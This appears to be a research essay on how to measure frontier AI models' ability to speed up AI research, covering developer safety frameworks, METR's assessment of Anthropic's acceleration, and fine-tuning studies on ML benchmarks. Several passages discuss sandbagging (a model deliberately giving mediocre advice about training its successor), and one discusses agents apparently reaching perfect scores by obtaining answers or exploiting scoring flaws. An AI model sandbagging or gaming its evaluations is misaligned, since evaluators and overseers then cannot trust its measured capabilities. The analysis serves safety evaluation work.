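OpenAI's own researchers are the people best placed to bring about AI self-improvement. If they have complete access to the model, OpenAI's rule that elicitation should match expected access calls for fine-tuning before the test. The risk of theft is another reason to fine-tune first, because a thief with the weights could also retrain the model.

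OpenAI could reply that its policy is to test the models it is about to deploy, including major agents that it deploys only internally, if they substantially extend what AI can do. If its researchers fine-tuned a model into a much better research agent, that agent would count as a new deployment and have its own tests, so OpenAI wouldn't need to guess in advance what its researchers might build.

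But somebody has to notice that the new agent is better. In a footnote, OpenAI writes that a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. The usual way to find out is to test it. Suppose a model scores 30 on a set of research tasks, where 50 is the indicative threshold, and a team then fine-tunes it for their own use. If nobody repeats the test, the Safety Advisory Group's report will still show a score of 30. If OpenAI had trained a similar version in advance and recorded 45, the group would know that fine-tuning could bring the model close to the threshold.

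Waiting to test the finished agent also leaves less time to react. OpenAI can delay a public release after a worrying result, but researchers can start using an internal tool as soon as it works.

A better defence of the policy is that earlier training on research may have left little for fine-tuning to add. To check this, somebody would have to try task-specific training on at least one frontier model. OpenAI could also measure how much its research speeds up, without having to decide which version of a model to test.

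OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, says that OpenAI also builds safety margins into its decisions. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. That is a sensible precaution, but a single test of a helpful-only model doesn't show how large the margin should be.

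### The newest documents

OpenAI's rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework* is part of a wider tightening of its safety practices. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was also strengthening its monitoring, adding safeguards earlier in development, applying stricter ones when it scaled up the later stages of training, and using more compute to study how its systems reason and act. Constantin estimated that the new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead. These measures are mostly ways to control a model, and they don't determine which version OpenAI should test for research ability.

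OpenAI was still using its existing *Preparedness Framework* on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practice, but this may or may not be the promised rewrite. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page include no new *Preparedness Framework*.

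On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards: sandboxes for models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protections against misuse after release.

Safety cases could give OpenAI a reason to return to task-specific training. If a safety case relied on the claim that a model can't yet automate AI research, a reviewer could fairly ask whether a week of fine-tuning would change that, and they couldn't tell from a helpful-only model's score. The timing would also suit AI R&D better than a test before public release, since an RL run may itself make the model good at research.

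In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model did not cross its AI R&D threshold, because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Comparing the models avoids part of the elicitation problem. If the same bad habit lowers both models' scores by ten points, their order stays the same, and Anthropic doesn't need to know exactly how good either could be.

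The conclusion still depends on Mythos 5 being below the threshold, which needs its own evidence. More elicitation could also change which model scores higher. If Sonnet 5 scored 40 and Mythos 5 scored 60, but training on similar tasks would add 30 points to Sonnet 5's score and 5 to Mythos 5's, Sonnet 5 would finish ahead by 70 to 65. Gains that different may be unlikely for two models from one company. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that two models with similar training share the same weaknesses and both score well below what they could do.

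## The case for measuring models as they are used

An evaluator can also skip the training and measure how much faster a developer's research goes when its staff use the model. The developer has probably already trained the model heavily on coding and research, with far more compute than an outside evaluator could afford, so a small additional run may add little. People worry about the speed of AI research, which an evaluator could try to observe directly rather than infer from a test.

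The point about earlier training is plausible but mostly a guess. OpenAI's framework doesn't rely on it and ties elicitation to who will have access. METR leaned the other way in 2024, when it thought that someone could probably improve agents built on GPT-4 significantly further, especially with access to the weights. Developers have since done much of that work themselves, though perhaps not evenly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its researchers' coding agents write. If OpenAI's training resembles that use, planning is the skill that an evaluator's training run could improve most.

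Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. On CORE-Bench, where a model reruns a published paper's code to confirm the results, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. That gain doesn't show how much time Anthropic's researchers used to spend rerunning papers, or what they do with the time they save.

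Ordinary use also provides some elicitation without a separate effort. Researchers try to get useful work out of the model every day, with good tools and on problems they care about. If an agent keeps quitting after forty minutes, someone who needs it to work longer will fix the problem.

### A doubling of the pace

Anthropic's safety policy has an AI R&D threshold that depends partly on the observed speed of progress. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed it, because the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers and had not dramatically accelerated progress. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the test for acceleration is whether the pace of progress has doubled and stayed there. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card's estimate of the speedup was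 1.5 times or more, which doesn't rule out a doubling.

To tell whether progress has doubled, Anthropic needs a measure of progress, and it uses test scores. Its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. The acceleration is then a ratio of slopes:

$$a = \frac{\text{index points gained per year now}}{\text{index points gained per year before}}.$$

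If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, $a$ is 1.9.

So this measure of research speed still depends on benchmarks. As with Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, an elicitation gap doesn't distort the result if it is the same for every model. But if the gap shrinks from eight points to five over a year, the index rises three points more than the models' ability, and progress looks faster than it was.

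METR spent eleven weeks from August to October examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. It found that the index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Overall, METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks has been about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The doubling could be an overestimate because the index favours work that is easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

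METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but is very unsure of that number. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was. Anthropic would then be at its threshold if it counted the whole acceleration, and slightly below it if it counted only AI's part. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already.

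This kind of measurement comes late, because a model's score reflects the tools researchers had while building it, not what the model will contribute to its successor. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists this among the method's limitations. Scores were already rising faster by then, but Anthropic attributed this to advances by human researchers.

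Publication adds a further delay. In an August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later reviewed public and private versions of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 then gave a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, three of which finished training between July and October.

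The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Someone who saw only the public models could have argued that scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise followed the old trend. This is a serious problem for an evaluator whose job is to give warning before a model crosses a threshold. Testing a partly trained model could give the warning earlier, if the elicitation were good enough.

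### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic also measures how much of its research is done by AI. Its September post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index. To build the index, Anthropic examines internal records, such as Slack messages, and places the work on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the main levels. At AL0, AI is not involved. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and at AL5 it is fully autonomous.

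By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26% in August. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and none of the work reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was partly rating its own contribution.

A share of the work is also hard to convert into a speed. Suppose that type $i$ of work used to take up a share $w_i$ of the total time, and that AI makes it $s_i$ times as fast. If nothing else changes, research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

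$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i / s_i}.$$

The table applies this to shares like Anthropic's, with two sets of hypothetical speedups.

| Type of work | Share of time | Modest speedups | Large speedups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude leads | 26% | 3 | 10 |
| Claude collaborates | 64% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Less AI involvement | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| All research | 100% | **1.3** | **1.8** |

Both columns fit the same index. The last row also shows how the remaining work limits the overall speedup. Even if everything Claude leads took no time, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, unless Claude also helped with the rest.

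Thomas Kwa of METR tried another way of estimating speed from the quantity of code. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line is as good and concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about the lines matters a great deal, since AI can easily write three hundred lines where a person would have written a hundred.

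Asking the researchers is no more reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because of problems with the sample size, the framing and how finely the questions divided the answers. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. In informal polls this autumn, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and individual productivity is not the same as the company's overall speed.

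### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI says it has met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI studied the tasks its researchers had given to coding agents. It grouped them by how long a person would probably have taken and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out tasks with an uncertain outcome. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several groups. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows for human direction, but tasks of that length are still well short of a few days' work.

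A success rate of this kind can change even if the agents don't, because the researchers choose the tasks. The rate goes up if they stop assigning tasks the agents tend to fail, and may go down if they assign more ambitious ones. A benchmark avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably also excludes some of the most open-ended research.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that works for eight hours without making progress adds as much to the total as one that finds an important bug in that time.

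The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown, and it expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) raises an objection that is harder to answer: OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its count of researchers' private sessions the way another group can rerun a benchmark.

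METR's visit to Anthropic is a partial remedy. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He may well be right, but the same argument would apply to almost any good evidence of this kind, so outsiders would have to trust the few people who had seen it.

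### Abilities that nobody uses

OpenAI's agents do little high-level planning, but this doesn't show that they are bad at it. OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and may never have handed that job over. If they let agents choose the experiments for a month and the agents did well, research might suddenly speed up without a new model or any sign in the earlier figures. A test that required planning could have revealed the ability beforehand.

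Similarly, if a model held back by giving mediocre advice about training its successor, but helped honestly with everything else, its users might think it was mediocre at that task. The measurement of research speed would be correct, but it would underestimate what the model could do if it stopped holding back or someone trained it to stop.

Researchers can also use a model less while its ability stays the same. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work with Astra because of its possible hacking ability. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to RL workloads with Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. An evaluator who judged Astra by how much researchers used it would have seen a steep decline, although Astra was as capable as before.

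### Leaving a margin

A compromise is to test the model without task-specific training and leave a safety margin for possible gains from later training and better tools. The evaluator then has to decide how many points that margin should be.

Tom Davidson and colleagues offered a unit for such estimates in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to raise performance by the same amount without it. If $P(C)$ is the score of a plain model trained with compute $C$, and an improvement lifts that model's score to $P^*$, the gain is the number $g$ for which

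$$P(gC) = P^*.$$

Suppose that a plain model scores 40, and that scores in its family rise by 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A new scaffold raises the score to 54. Without the scaffold, the developer would have needed about five times the compute to reach 54, since $20 \log_{10} 5 \approx 14$. The scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is therefore about 5. If a developer has set its threshold at 50 and expects improvements equivalent to up to five times the compute, it should start to act when a model scores 36.

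Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the improvements they reviewed helped more than a fivefold increase in compute would. But the gain from a tool such as a web browser depends heavily on the task, so a figure from one benchmark may be badly wrong for machine learning research.

In 2024 work on the same problem, METR measured how much improvements made after initial training helped agents on a mixed set of new tasks. METR thought the results were good enough for "very approximate estimates" of how a model would perform with more elicitation, but recognized that they could be too high or too low. The tasks may have suited the best GPT-4 agents too closely, which would exaggerate the gains, while a team with access to the weights could probably have achieved larger gains.

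A margin taken from GPT-4 agents could be too large for a model that has already had a lot of agent training, or too small if researchers have since found better ways to train. To check a margin, an evaluator would have to keep a model's original score, retest the same model a year later with the best tools and training available, and see whether it had improved by more than the margin. METR's study of Anthropic compares successive models, so it isn't a check of this kind, but it is relevant to how often to test. If a developer sized its margin to cover a year of progress at the old pace, and the pace has since doubled, the margin will cover about six months.

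## How much training raises scores on machine learning research tasks

Evaluators who leave a margin for later training need to estimate how much it can raise scores. Several research groups have measured this on open models by training on some machine learning tasks and testing on others. Most used MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 of the easier competitions in MLE-bench. On that test, *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) raised a model's medal rate from 37.9% to 72.7%, while another group gained only one to three medals.

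A model can learn from a stronger model's transcripts or from the results of its own attempts. The stronger model's transcripts may contain methods the weaker model would never have produced, so only gains from its own attempts could count as bringing out an ability it already had. An evaluator needs to know which kind of training raised the score, as well as by how much.

### One medal or two

Zhou and colleagues built 848 synthetic training tasks from 60 MLE-bench competitions outside the Lite set. They gave each task a tiny dataset so that the agent's code would run quickly. They then used RL to train three Qwen3 models on these tasks. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on transcripts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 working on the 60 original competitions.

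They report that RL raised the medal rate by 20.3% to 66.9% relative to the models that had imitated Claude. With only 22 competitions in the test, the same results look more modest as counts:

| Model | Untrained | SFT | RL | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 (13.6%) | 3 (13.6%) | 5 (22.7%) | 5 (22.7%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 (18.2%) | 4 (18.2%) | 5 (22.7%) | 6 (27.3%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 (13.6%) | 5 (22.7%) | 6 (27.3%) | 6 (27.3%) |

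The 66.9% is the difference between three medals and five, and the 20.3% between five and six. Zhou and colleagues give no error bars, and one lucky competition would change any of these medal rates by 4.5 points. All three models improved with RL, which is somewhat reassuring. Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, won seven medals in the same scaffold, one more than the best trained model.

Some of the 30B model's gain came from making more valid submissions. It made a valid submission in 15 of the 22 competitions before RL and in all 22 after. The share of its valid submissions that won medals rose less, from 20% to 27%. Evaluators following METR's procedure would manually correct many failures to submit, so they might have recovered part of the gain from extra submissions without any training. The 8B model, by contrast, made one fewer valid submission after RL, but the share that won medals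 rose from 20% to 36%.

The result also depended on how the researchers scored the attempts during training. Their milestone reward was

$$r = 0.1f + 0.3E + 0.1M + 0.2B + 0.2S + 0.1G,$$

where $f$ is the share of steps in which the model used the required format for its reasoning. The other letters are each 1 or 0: $E$ for producing a valid output file, $M$ for beating the median threshold, and $B$, $S$ and $G$ for reaching the bronze, silver and gold thresholds. If the model always uses the right format, an attempt that crashes earns 0.1, one with valid but poor predictions earns 0.4, and one that reaches silver earns 0.9.

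Zhou and colleagues repeated the training with a sparser reward, $0.1f + 0.9G$, under which a silver-medal attempt earns no more than one that crashes. Small models rarely reach gold, so nearly all their attempts earned the same reward and gave them little to learn from. After this training, the three models won three, four and three medals, the same as before.

An evaluator who had tried only the sparse reward would have concluded that training adds nothing. This is a reason to be careful with negative results, since training can fail to raise a score either because the model lacks the ability or because the evaluator set up the training badly.

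### Imitating a stronger model

Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, tested imitation on a larger scale. GPT-5 proposed research topics, found a public dataset for each, and wrote a baseline solution and a scoring script. Automatic checks left 555 usable tasks from 1,000 initial topics. GPT-5 then attempted these tasks many times, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 17,000 of its better transcripts.

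They tested the models on the 13 tasks of MLGym and combined the results into one number, called AUP, for which higher is better. They ran the test with three random seeds, which allows a rough check of the uncertainty. The 8B model's mean rose from 0.8915 to 0.9727, with standard deviations of 0.0371 and 0.0656. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0371^2}{3} + \frac{0.0656^2}{3}} \approx 0.0435,$$

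so the gain of 0.0812 is about 1.9 standard errors. With only three runs on each side, a difference has to exceed roughly three standard errors to pass the usual 5% test.

| Model | Untrained | Trained | Relative gain | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9107 | 0.9628 | 5.7% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.8915 | 0.9727 | 9.1% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.9290 | 0.9840 | 5.9% | 2.3 |

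The largest gain is the least certain. When Cai and colleagues repeated the training itself with different seeds, the gains shrank to 4.4% for the 8B model and 4.0% for the 14B model. These smaller figures are probably better estimates of what others would get from the same procedure.

As in Zhou's experiment, much of the improvement came from more runs producing a valid result. The untrained 8B model produced a valid solution in 21 of 39 runs, and the fine-tuned one in 38. The untrained models often repeated the same useless edit until they ran out of attempts. This may have been a habit that a good scaffold could interrupt, or the models may have been unable to come up with anything else to try.

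A few of the results after training are implausibly good. The published mean and deviation for the fine-tuned 8B model on CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification task, are possible only if two of its three runs scored exactly 100%. At 14B, two of the three runs on image captioning must have earned a perfect BLEU score, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches human-written captions. Earning that score legitimately would require reproducing those captions word for word. It seems much more likely that the agents obtained the answers or found a flaw in the scoring, in which case some of the rise in AUP isn't a gain in research ability.

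The models also improved on MLAgentBench, a separate set of machine learning problems with different code and scoring scripts. The 4B model's score rose from 0 to 0.101, the 8B model's from 0.044 to 0.215, and the 14B model's from 0.126 to 0.420. The 14B model's score more than tripled, but scores varied so much between seeds that the gain is about 2.2 standard errors.

To test how much the gains depended on having GPT-5 as the teacher, the researchers had the open model Qwen3-32B attempt the same tasks and trained on 2,100 of its transcripts. The mean AUP rose by only about 3%. The 8B model's score rose on one seed, fell on another and stayed the same on the third, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether a weaker teacher is good enough.

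Imitation can also make an agent worse. Zhou and colleagues tested their models on 62 further Kaggle competitions from MLE-Dojo, using a measure called HumanRank. An agent that places $p$th among $N$ entries scores $1 - p/N$, averaged over a competition's public and private leaderboards. In MLE-Dojo's own scaffold, imitating Claude lowered the 30B model's score from 29.12 to 7.34 (on a scale of 100), because the model had learned to work in a different scaffold and rarely made a valid submission in this one. The version trained by RL rose to 38.56, the 32.4% improvement that Zhou and colleagues report.

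Sixty competitions may have been too few to learn from. Training in *MLExpert*, which produced much larger gains, also began with imitation. The researchers kept only transcripts that led to a good score. If the agent's work got worse after its best submission, they cut off the transcript near that submission so the model wouldn't learn to imitate the decline.

### Learning from its own attempts

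Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest evidence about trial and error. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters by RL, without a stronger teacher model. They split the MLE-Dojo competitions into training and test sets with a similar mix of data types. The score is the agent's average percentile on the real competition's leaderboard over eight attempts at each task.

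| | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| RL with rewards from running the code | 15.2 | 18.8 |
| RL with predicted rewards only | 12.9 | 16.1 |
| RL with predicted rewards and some real ones | 16.4 | 21.6 |

Ordinary RL roughly doubled both scores, though the 9B agent still beat only about 19% of human entrants on average. Scores also rose on DSBench, a data science benchmark that shares no tasks with the training set, from 17.1 to 25.7 for the 4B model and from 23.9 to 31.2 for the 9B model.

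The predicted rewards came from a "world model", here an unchanged copy of the model being trained. It read the agent's code and predicted the score that code would get. These predictions have errors, so in the full method Yang and colleagues also ran the code for about 10% of the groups of attempts and used the results to correct the predictions. For example, if the copy predicted 0.6 for solutions that scored 0.4, the method would lower later predictions of 0.6. It also gave the real results more weight when the predictions were less reliable.

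Predicted rewards alone produced about 70% of the gain that real ones did, at both sizes. In those runs, the model never saw its code's scores, and only a copy of itself judged its work. The training tasks were the only new information from outside, so the model must already have been able to recognise better solutions more reliably than it produced them. Of all these results, this one is the closest to a case of training drawing out an ability the model already had.

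Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) combined the two kinds of learning in *ML-Agent*. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 transcripts of a GPT-4o-mini agent working on nine tasks, then applied RL one step at a time. At each step, the model started from a point that the GPT-4o-mini agent had reached and proposed a single action. The reward was −1 for an error or an invalid action, 0 for a harmless action that changed nothing, and otherwise the improvement in the score, scaled by the distance between the baseline and the best human result.

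Across 13 test tasks, including three used in training, the agent's average improvement over its starting script rose from 1.43% before training to 16.40% after. On the ten held-out tasks alone, the average after training was 15.9%, mostly because of large improvements on two tasks, one involving whales (72.9%) and one on removing noise from documents (52.4%). The median improvement on the held-out tasks was about 1.8% after training, compared with 0.9% before. These aren't strictly before-and-after comparisons, because the untrained scores come from a version of the model that its maker had already tuned to follow instructions, while training began from the version without that tuning.

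Imitation alone left the average gain on held-out tasks near zero. Adding RL on three, six and nine tasks raised it to about 3%, 6% and 16%. When Liu and colleagues used RL without the imitation stage, the average gain on held-out tasks was −6.2%, meaning the agent's changes made the scripts worse. The model apparently had to learn from examples before RL could help. The RL attempts also started from positions that the teacher model had reached, so they were not entirely independent of it.

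The gain was still increasing at nine training tasks, so an evaluator who can train on only three may measure a small improvement where a developer with hundreds would find a large one.

### The largest gains

The two most successful projects both combined imitation with RL and started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer open model than Zhou's. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, describes a collection of 5,758 machine learning tasks and a scaffold that evolves programs. The scaffold chooses whether the model next drafts a solution, improves one, debugs one or combines two earlier ones. The researchers trained the model on these four operations. With the scaffold unchanged, the model's medal rate on MLE-bench Lite rose from 39.4% to 60.6% after training.

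Du and colleagues left more of the decisions to the model, which chose its own experiments over as much as 12 hours. They trained it in three stages:

| Stage | Medal rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.9% | |
| Imitation of general coding and tool use | 47.0% | 9.1 |
| Imitation of machine learning engineering | 62.1% | 15.1 |
| RL on machine learning tasks | 72.7% | 10.6 |

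The RL stage addresses two of the difficulties of training on long tasks. It divides each run into windows that each end with the result of an experiment, rather than giving every action the same credit when the run ends. The actions in a window share a reward of −1 if they cause a crash, −0.6 if there is nothing to score, about −0.4 for a valid submission below medal standard, about 1 for bronze or silver, and about 2 for gold. The agent also gets a small bonus or penalty depending on whether it did better than in its previous submission. The algorithm uses these rewards directly rather than comparing attempts with one another, so training makes the model less likely to repeat what it did even when every attempt crashes.

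About 70% of the total gain came from imitation, and part of that came from practice in general coding, which isn't task-specific. The 10.6 points from RL are a fairer estimate of what the model gained from its own attempts, although RL might have added more, or much less, if it had come before imitation.

The percentages are consistent with three runs at each of the 22 competitions, which would make 66 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the whole gain of 34.8 points would be about 4.3 standard errors, far too large to be luck. The gain from RL is only seven more medals, which would be about 1.3 standard errors. This is a rough check because attempts at the same competition tend to succeed or fail together.

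The projects also differ in how far they separated training from testing. MLE-Dojo contains many of the same competitions as MLE-bench, so *AceGRPO* (2026), another RL project, removed 68 of them from its training data before testing. Du and colleagues and the Frontis researchers also excluded overlapping tasks. Even so, most of these models were trained on Kaggle-style problems and tested on Kaggle problems. The results show how much training on closely related tasks can raise scores, which is what an evaluator deciding on task-specific training wants to know, but they are weaker evidence about research in general.

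| Study | Base model | Training | Test | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | SFT on GPT-4o-mini transcripts, then RL, on 9 tasks | Mean gain over starting script, 13 tasks | 1.4% | 16.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | RL on 848 synthetic tasks | MLE-bench Lite, medal rate | 13.6% | 27.3% |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | SFT on 17,000 GPT-5 transcripts | MLAgentBench | 0.126 | 0.420 |
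| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | RL on MLE-Dojo tasks, real rewards | Other MLE-Dojo tasks, percentile | 9.6 | 18.8 |
| *Frontis-MA1* | Qwen3.6-35B | SFT, then RL | MLE-bench Lite, medal rate | 39.4% | 60.6% |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | SFT in two stages, then RL | MLE-bench Lite, medal rate | 37.9% | 72.7% |

### How much a better scaffold would have done

All these studies compare a trained model with an untrained one, usually in a single scaffold. An evaluator has a slightly different question, because the alternative to training is to give the untrained model the best scaffold available. If $U(s)$ and $T(s)$ are the scores of the untrained and trained models in scaffold $s$, the quantity to look at is

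$$\max_s T(s) - \max_s U(s).$$

Zhou and colleagues tested their models in three scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold often affected scores more than training did. The untrained 14B model won four medals in ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, and six in AIDE, which searches through many versions of a program. RL raised the ReAct total only to five. The model's best score in any scaffold was 27.3% before training and 31.8% after, a gain of one medal.

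RL raised the 30B model's medal count from three to six in ReAct, but the model won three in AIDE with or without RL. Across scaffolds, the best score was four medals without training and six with it, a gain of two instead of the three in ReAct alone. On MLE-Dojo, moving the untrained 14B model from MLE-Dojo's scaffold to AIDE raised its HumanRank from 9.62 to 37.73, and RL then added 0.13.

The gains in *MLExpert* are more robust. The untrained model did a little better in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, than in the researchers' own scaffold, with a medal rate of 42.4%. Measured from that higher baseline, training added about 30 points instead of 35. When the trained model was also run in Claude Code, it reached 69.7%, so most of the gain carried over.

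*Frontis-MA1* tested the scaffold and the training separately on NatureBench Lite, ten tasks that ask the agent to match the best published result on a scientific problem. The researchers' scaffold raised the number of successes from two to five with the same model, and training the model raised it from five to seven with the same scaffold. Ten tasks is a very small sample, but the pattern is plausible because training and scaffolding can each fix problems that the other doesn't. An evaluator who has done one of them well should still expect some improvement from the other.

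### Frontier models

None of these projects trained a frontier model. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to test for misuse, so that work doesn't show how much training raises scores on AI research tasks. Developers may well have measured this for their own models. Outsiders have to extrapolate from small models, and there are good arguments both for expecting frontier models to gain less and for expecting them to gain more.

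Frontier models can already do much of what the small models learned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a valid submission in 21 of the 22 competitions in Zhou's test without any special training, so training could have added almost nothing to its rate of valid submissions. The first 9 points in Du's result came from general practice in coding and using tools, which a frontier model has already had. A frontier model also has few or no stronger models to learn from. Its developer could use transcripts from human experts or the best of its own transcripts, but nobody can give it the equivalent of the 17,000 GPT-5 transcripts that a Qwen model received. The RL results are therefore more relevant to frontier models than the totals.

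MLE-bench Lite is also becoming too easy to show a large gain. In Du's scaffold, the untrained GPT-5.6 Sol won medals at a rate of 77.3%, so training could add at most 22.7 points. Estimates of the actual gain depend on how one extrapolates from Du's small-model results. Adding the same 34.8 points, or applying the same relative gain, gives a score above 100%. If training instead multiplied the odds of a medal by the same factor as in Du, GPT-5.6 Sol would reach about 94% with the full training (a factor of about 4.4) or about 85% with the RL stage alone (about 1.6). There is no particular reason to think the odds behave this way, so the small-model results leave the likely gain very uncertain.

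In these studies, better models gained at least as much as weaker ones. The Frontis researchers' method raised the score of an older 30B model by 18.2 points and that of the stronger 35B model by 21.2. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with real rewards, the 9B model gained 9.2 percentiles and the 4B model 7.9. In Cai and colleagues' study, larger models gained more on MLAgentBench. All these models are small by current standards, so the trend may not hold at the frontier.

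GPT-5's results on the 555 tasks in *ML-AutoResearch* suggest that a frontier model of 2025 still had room to learn. In up to 256 attempts at each task, it beat the baseline consistently on 175 tasks, sometimes on another 185, and never on the remaining 195. The 185 would be the most useful for RL, which depends on occasional successes. The 195 are harder to interpret because GPT-5 had written the tasks itself, so some may have been faulty or had baselines that left nothing to improve.

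Small models can't be used to study how much training helps on the hardest tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues consider the tasks in ResearchGym too hard for training smaller models, and even GPT-5 beat the baselines in only 1 of 15 runs. If every run had that chance of success, about 76% of groups of four attempts, the group size in Zhou's training, would contain no success to learn from. Partial credit would help, and a stronger model would succeed more often, so it could learn from tasks on which a Qwen model learns nothing. Any large gains from training a frontier model may come on long research problems like these, where experiments on small models are least able to measure them.

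## Whether training reveals an ability or teaches one

In Du and colleagues' experiment, training raised a model's medal rate from 37.9% to 72.7%. If the training taught the model how to win the extra medals, 37.9% was a fair score for the original model, and 72.7% is the score of a model with a new ability. If the original model already had the ability and training only got the model to use it, the 37.9% score was too low.

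In AI R&D, whether training reveals an ability or teaches one mostly doesn't matter to a developer that can train its own models. Either way, the higher score shows what the developer can achieve, and its researchers will benefit as much from a newly learned ability as from one the model already had. But a hidden ability can appear without any training, because someone finds a better prompt or a sandbagging model stops sandbagging, while a missing ability has to be taught, which takes data, computers and time. An evaluator who discovers a hidden ability should also doubt the model's other scores, whereas a model that learns from practice gives no reason for suspicion.

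### Models with a known hidden ability

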